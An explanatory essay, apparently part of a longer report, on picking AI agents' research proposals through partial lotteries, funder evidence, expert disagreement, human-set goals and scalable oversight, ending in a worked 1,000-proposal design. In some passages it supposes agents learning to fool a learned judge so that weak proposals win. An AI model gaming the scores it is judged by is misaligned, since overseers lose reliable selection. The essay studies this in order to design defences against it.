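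In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws lots among those. Many funders also have a top group that wins automatically. The method suits reviewers whose scores are more reliable for rejecting weak work than for picking the best. It could also suit agents, because an agent gains nothing by raising its score past the threshold if every proposal above it has the same chance.

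The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small grants since 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and also found a disproportionate rise in Asian applicants. Attracting new applicants benefits a funder, but it matters little to a laboratory whose proposals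 all come from its own agents. The laboratory would want to know whether the research got better. The Academy can't tell yet, which is partly why it has extended its trial to 2028.

The fullest evaluation so far covers the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants for risky research. Reviewers assess anonymous proposals, and the fund draws lots among those that pass. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) found no systematic difference in short-term citation impact between the programme's projects and the fund's ordinary grants. Citations varied more among 1000 Ideas projects, with a standard deviation of 3.0 after adjustment, compared with 2.5 for ordinary ones. Vingre and colleagues take this as a sign that the programme supports riskier work. But the gap was almost the same between unsuccessful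 applicants to the two programmes (3.0 and 2.5), so the wider spread may come from the kind of researcher who applies. The programmes also differ in grant size, length and anonymity, so the evaluation can't isolate the effect of the lottery.

A fair lottery can help novel applicants only by removing a penalty that reviewers would otherwise have imposed. Outside the draw, applicants one standard deviation higher on one measure of novelty were about two percentage points less likely to win. Vingre and colleagues also report that applicants with more novel publication records did better in the draw, and in *Funding high-risk research* Vingre presents this as evidence that a lottery changes what gets funded. But a fair draw can't favour novel applicants, so that result was either luck or a flaw in the comparison.

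Evidence on partial lotteries from elsewhere is also thin. NERC (2025), which funds environmental science in Britain, found a small effect on bias that was often not statistically significant. A lottery can't undo bias in the earlier step that decides who enters it. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, concludes in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence is too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective.

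A lottery gives funders a fair comparison between similar proposals. A study involving HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford, followed 88 researchers who had entered New Zealand's lottery for medical research grants. Winners produced 0.95 times as many publications as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), so the study was too small to show whether the money helped. It also couldn't test the reviewers' judgement, since everyone in the draw had passed the same review. To test that judgement, a funder has to select some proposals by jury and others by lot, as the Volkswagen Foundation did with a single pool of applicants. DORA (2025), which campaigns for better research assessment, reports that the foundation's lottery brought in more early-career researchers, women and minority subjects, but this describes who won and doesn't test the jury's judgement.

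A funder can also hold the lottery before the review. *Lottery before peer review* describes a large German funder that did this at an estimated cost 68% lower than that of the conventional procedure. If agents write more proposals than experts can read, a laboratory could likewise choose at random which ones the experts review. It would lose good and bad proposals at the same rate, but it wouldn't have to trust a trained model to sort them.

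### What a lottery gives up

Drawing lots ignores any information left in the scores. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) estimated this loss with 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have selected papers 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a lottery would (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7). A funder that used a lottery would probably lose less, because Wang's lottery covered all the rejected papers, including very weak ones. The calculation leaves out the 30% of rejected papers without a citation record.

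A sharp threshold causes another problem, which is that one reviewer's small error can decide whether a proposal enters the draw at all. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested two existing designs on real reviews. Changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They recommend a lottery in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

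chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1

The funder chooses the slope *w*, then sets *b* so that the chances add up to the number of places. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6. A score of 0.4 then gives a 20% chance and a score of 0.7 gives 80%. Proposals below 0.3 have no chance, and those above 0.8 are certain to win. The method gets closer to a pure lottery as the slope flattens and closer to a ranking as it steepens. A laboratory could therefore start with a gentle slope and make it steeper if high-scoring proposals do better.

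### Does disagreement mark out promising work?

Averaging can hide a proposal that one expert loves and the others dislike. If breakthroughs tend to divide people, an agent trained on average scores will learn to avoid them. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this with 227 funded biomedical applications, most of which had about ten reviewers. Applications with the best average scores received about twice the normal number of citations for their field and year. Citations were not associated with either the standard deviation of the scores or the gap between the highest and lowest. If disagreement marked high-risk, high-reward work, citations should also have varied more among divisive applications, but they did not.

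This result covers only one kind of disagreement. The funder accepted 11% of applications, so an application that only one reviewer liked was almost never funded. Among the funded applications, the standard deviation of reviewers' scores correlated at 0.80 with the worst score and only 0.05 with the best, so the most divisive ones usually had one strong critic and several supporters. Barnett and colleagues' data suggest that a lone objection isn't a sign of hidden promise, but they contain too few applications with a lone supporter to test whether that kind of disagreement predicts success.

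Wang's study of rejected papers covers the missing cases. It mainly tested the reasoning behind "golden tickets", which the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used since 2017 to let one reviewer overrule a panel and fund a proposal. Wang ranked papers by how far their highest score stood above their second highest, after adjusting for the average. The papers selected this way did about as well as papers chosen by lottery (1.1 percentile points lower, 95% interval 3.6 lower to 1.0 higher) and clearly worse than those with the best average scores. Wang also matched 698 pairs of papers with the same average, year and number of reviewers, where only one of the two had a reviewer score high enough for acceptance. The two groups had almost identical citations.

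Real golden tickets might still work better. A reviewer with only one ticket has to choose carefully, and may know something that a score doesn't capture. Wang also measured average citations, and an average could hide a few spectacular successes. But so far there is no good reason to give an agent a bonus for proposals that divide experts.

Disagreement among experts is more useful than agreement for deciding what to test. Suppose experts agree that 10% of experiments of one type will succeed. For another type, half of them expect 20% to succeed and half expect none to. Averaging their forecasts gives a single experiment of either type a 10% chance of success. If the optimists are right about the second type, a laboratory that runs 20 cheap experiments has a 99% chance of at least one success. A small trial will therefore almost certainly show whether to run hundreds more or stop. To find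 such cases, developers need to keep each expert's verdict and reasons, and train the learned judge to predict the range of opinions as well as the average.

### Leaving the goals to people

People could also choose the problem and the measure of success, while agents work on the measurable parts of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to work this way in the early stages of automation. Later, agents would propose their own research programmes and measures, and people would act more like a funding body, steering the work and allocating resources.

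The main argument for keeping people in charge of the measures is that a bad measure misdirects every agent that optimises it, rather than wasting a single experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect measures designed by agents to have flaws that are harder for people to spot. Some choices of goal also depend on what people want, since no experiment can show that curing one disease matters more than curing another.

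The division is not clean, because even a job that seems well defined involves judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model for bad behaviour still decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. These small choices can determine what people later conclude, so people need to check a sample of them.

One objection is that human direction limits speed. If people's decisions take up 10% of a project's time and agents do the other 90% fifty times faster, the whole project goes only about 8.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only ten times faster. The limit is less severe if people make a few decisions that each guide a lot of work, such as choosing a problem that can direct thousands of experiments, and much more severe if agents have to ask for approval at every step.

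Another objection is that models' judgement is improving quickly while people's is not. Opus 5.5 already beats experts at choosing experiments for a set problem, and Anthropic's models have become much better at suggesting the next step in a stalled project. This is a good reason to let agents make most tactical choices now, but a weaker reason to let them choose the problems. Those tests set the problem in advance, and agents did far worse in *IdeaTaste*, which did not. A laboratory could give agents a fixed share of its computing for problems of their own choice and increase the share if the results justify it.

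### Training on easier tasks or smaller questions

All these designs limit the damage from poor judgement without improving the judgement. Developers could try to improve it by selecting and training their experts more carefully, or by using structured discussion. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods would be enough for the hardest questions and discuss two more ambitious approaches.

One is generalization, in which developers train an agent on a task they can check and hope that the skill carries over to one they can't. For instance, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. For research taste, they could train an agent to predict which experiments will succeed and hope that it also learns to choose which problems to study. How to tell whether the skill has carried over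 is an open problem, because if developers could measure performance on the harder task, they could train on it directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or finding a better way to evaluate the harder task.

Models' existing successes, such as writing well, may not be a good guide to how well they will choose research directions. Good writing is hard to define, but people recognise it fairly reliably and can give useful feedback. They have much more trouble recognising a good research direction.

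The other approach is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they couldn't evaluate unaided. Most versions split a hard judgement into smaller ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until a person has to check only the point the argument depends on. This seems to suit part of research taste, since more than a third of the disagreements over the TASTE proposals came from misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge, which people could check separately.

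But some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how much people can learn about a larger model from an experiment on a small one. Splitting helps only if those questions are easier than the original. Someone also has to combine the answers. Suppose a proposal will succeed only if its method works, the result carries over to larger models and other researchers can use it, and each has a 50% chance. If the three are independent, the proposal has a 12.5% chance of success. If they all depend entirely on the same assumption, it has a 50% chance. People could get all three smaller answers right and still be wrong about the proposal by a factor of four. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods have no satisfactory way of handling such connections.

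Researchers can test both approaches on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise tasks that experts can check, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended.

### An example with 1,000 proposals and 50 places

Suppose a laboratory's agents have written 1,000 proposals, but it has enough computing power to run only 50. It has to decide how far to trust the proposals' scores, which correlate with their true value at 0.3. Both the scores and the true values follow bell curves. The table shows how many of the ten best proposals the laboratory should expect to run. In the last column, 50 proposals of ordinary quality have fooled the judge and received the 50 highest scores.

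| How the laboratory fills the 50 places | Honest scores | Top 50 fooled the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 highest scores | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| The 25 highest, plus 25 drawn from the rest of the top half | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 drawn from the top half | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 drawn from all the proposals | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking proposals by score is clearly best if the scores are reliable, but it is no better than a pure lottery if agents have learned to exploit them. The laboratory doesn't know which is true, so it could reasonably fill half the places by score and half by lottery. It would lose some good proposals if the scores are reliable, but it would also have a way to find out whether they are.

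| Step | Who or what decides | Proposals left | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem, the cost limit and the measure of success | Senior researchers | 1,000 | Their reasons and predictions |
| Remove duplicates and proposals that can't run or cost too much | Software, with human spot checks | 800 | The reason for each removal |
| Discard the lower-scoring half | A learned judge | 400 | Every score |
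| Discard the weakest quarter | Two experts per proposal, working separately | 300 | Each expert's score, confidence and reasons |
| Choose which to run | Expert scores and a lottery | 50 | How each proposal was chosen, and its chance of selection |
| Assess the results | A hidden test, and experts who don't know how each proposal was chosen | 50 | All results, including failures |

At six minutes per proposal, the experts would spend 80 hours reading, or a day's work for ten people. The laboratory then gives 25 places to the proposals with the highest average expert scores, taking at most three from any group of similar ideas. Another 20 go to proposals drawn from the remaining 275, at most one from each group, so that the draw covers a wide range of ideas. The last five go to proposals drawn from the 500 that the learned judge or the experts discarded. Proposals that divided the experts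 get no special treatment, but some will turn up in the draw, and the laboratory can use the separate scores to see how they did.

Comparing the 25 top-scoring proposals with the 20 from the main draw tests whether expert scores predict success among proposals that pass the screening. If 30% of the top-scoring proposals succeeded and 18% of the others did, one round would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference, while ten rounds would have about an 85% chance.

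The five discarded proposals test the screening. If one of them succeeded, the best estimate would be that the laboratory had discarded 100 good proposals, but the true number could range from about 3 to 360. This estimate would also improve with more rounds, and grant funders almost never have this information.

The laboratory should train its agents on the measured results, because rewarding them for being selected would make the experts' scores the target again. After several rounds, if the top-scoring proposals have done clearly better than those from the draw, they should get more of the 50 places. If they have done no better, the laboratory could use the experts only for screening and stop ranking the proposals that pass, provided that the discarded proposals are in fact worse.
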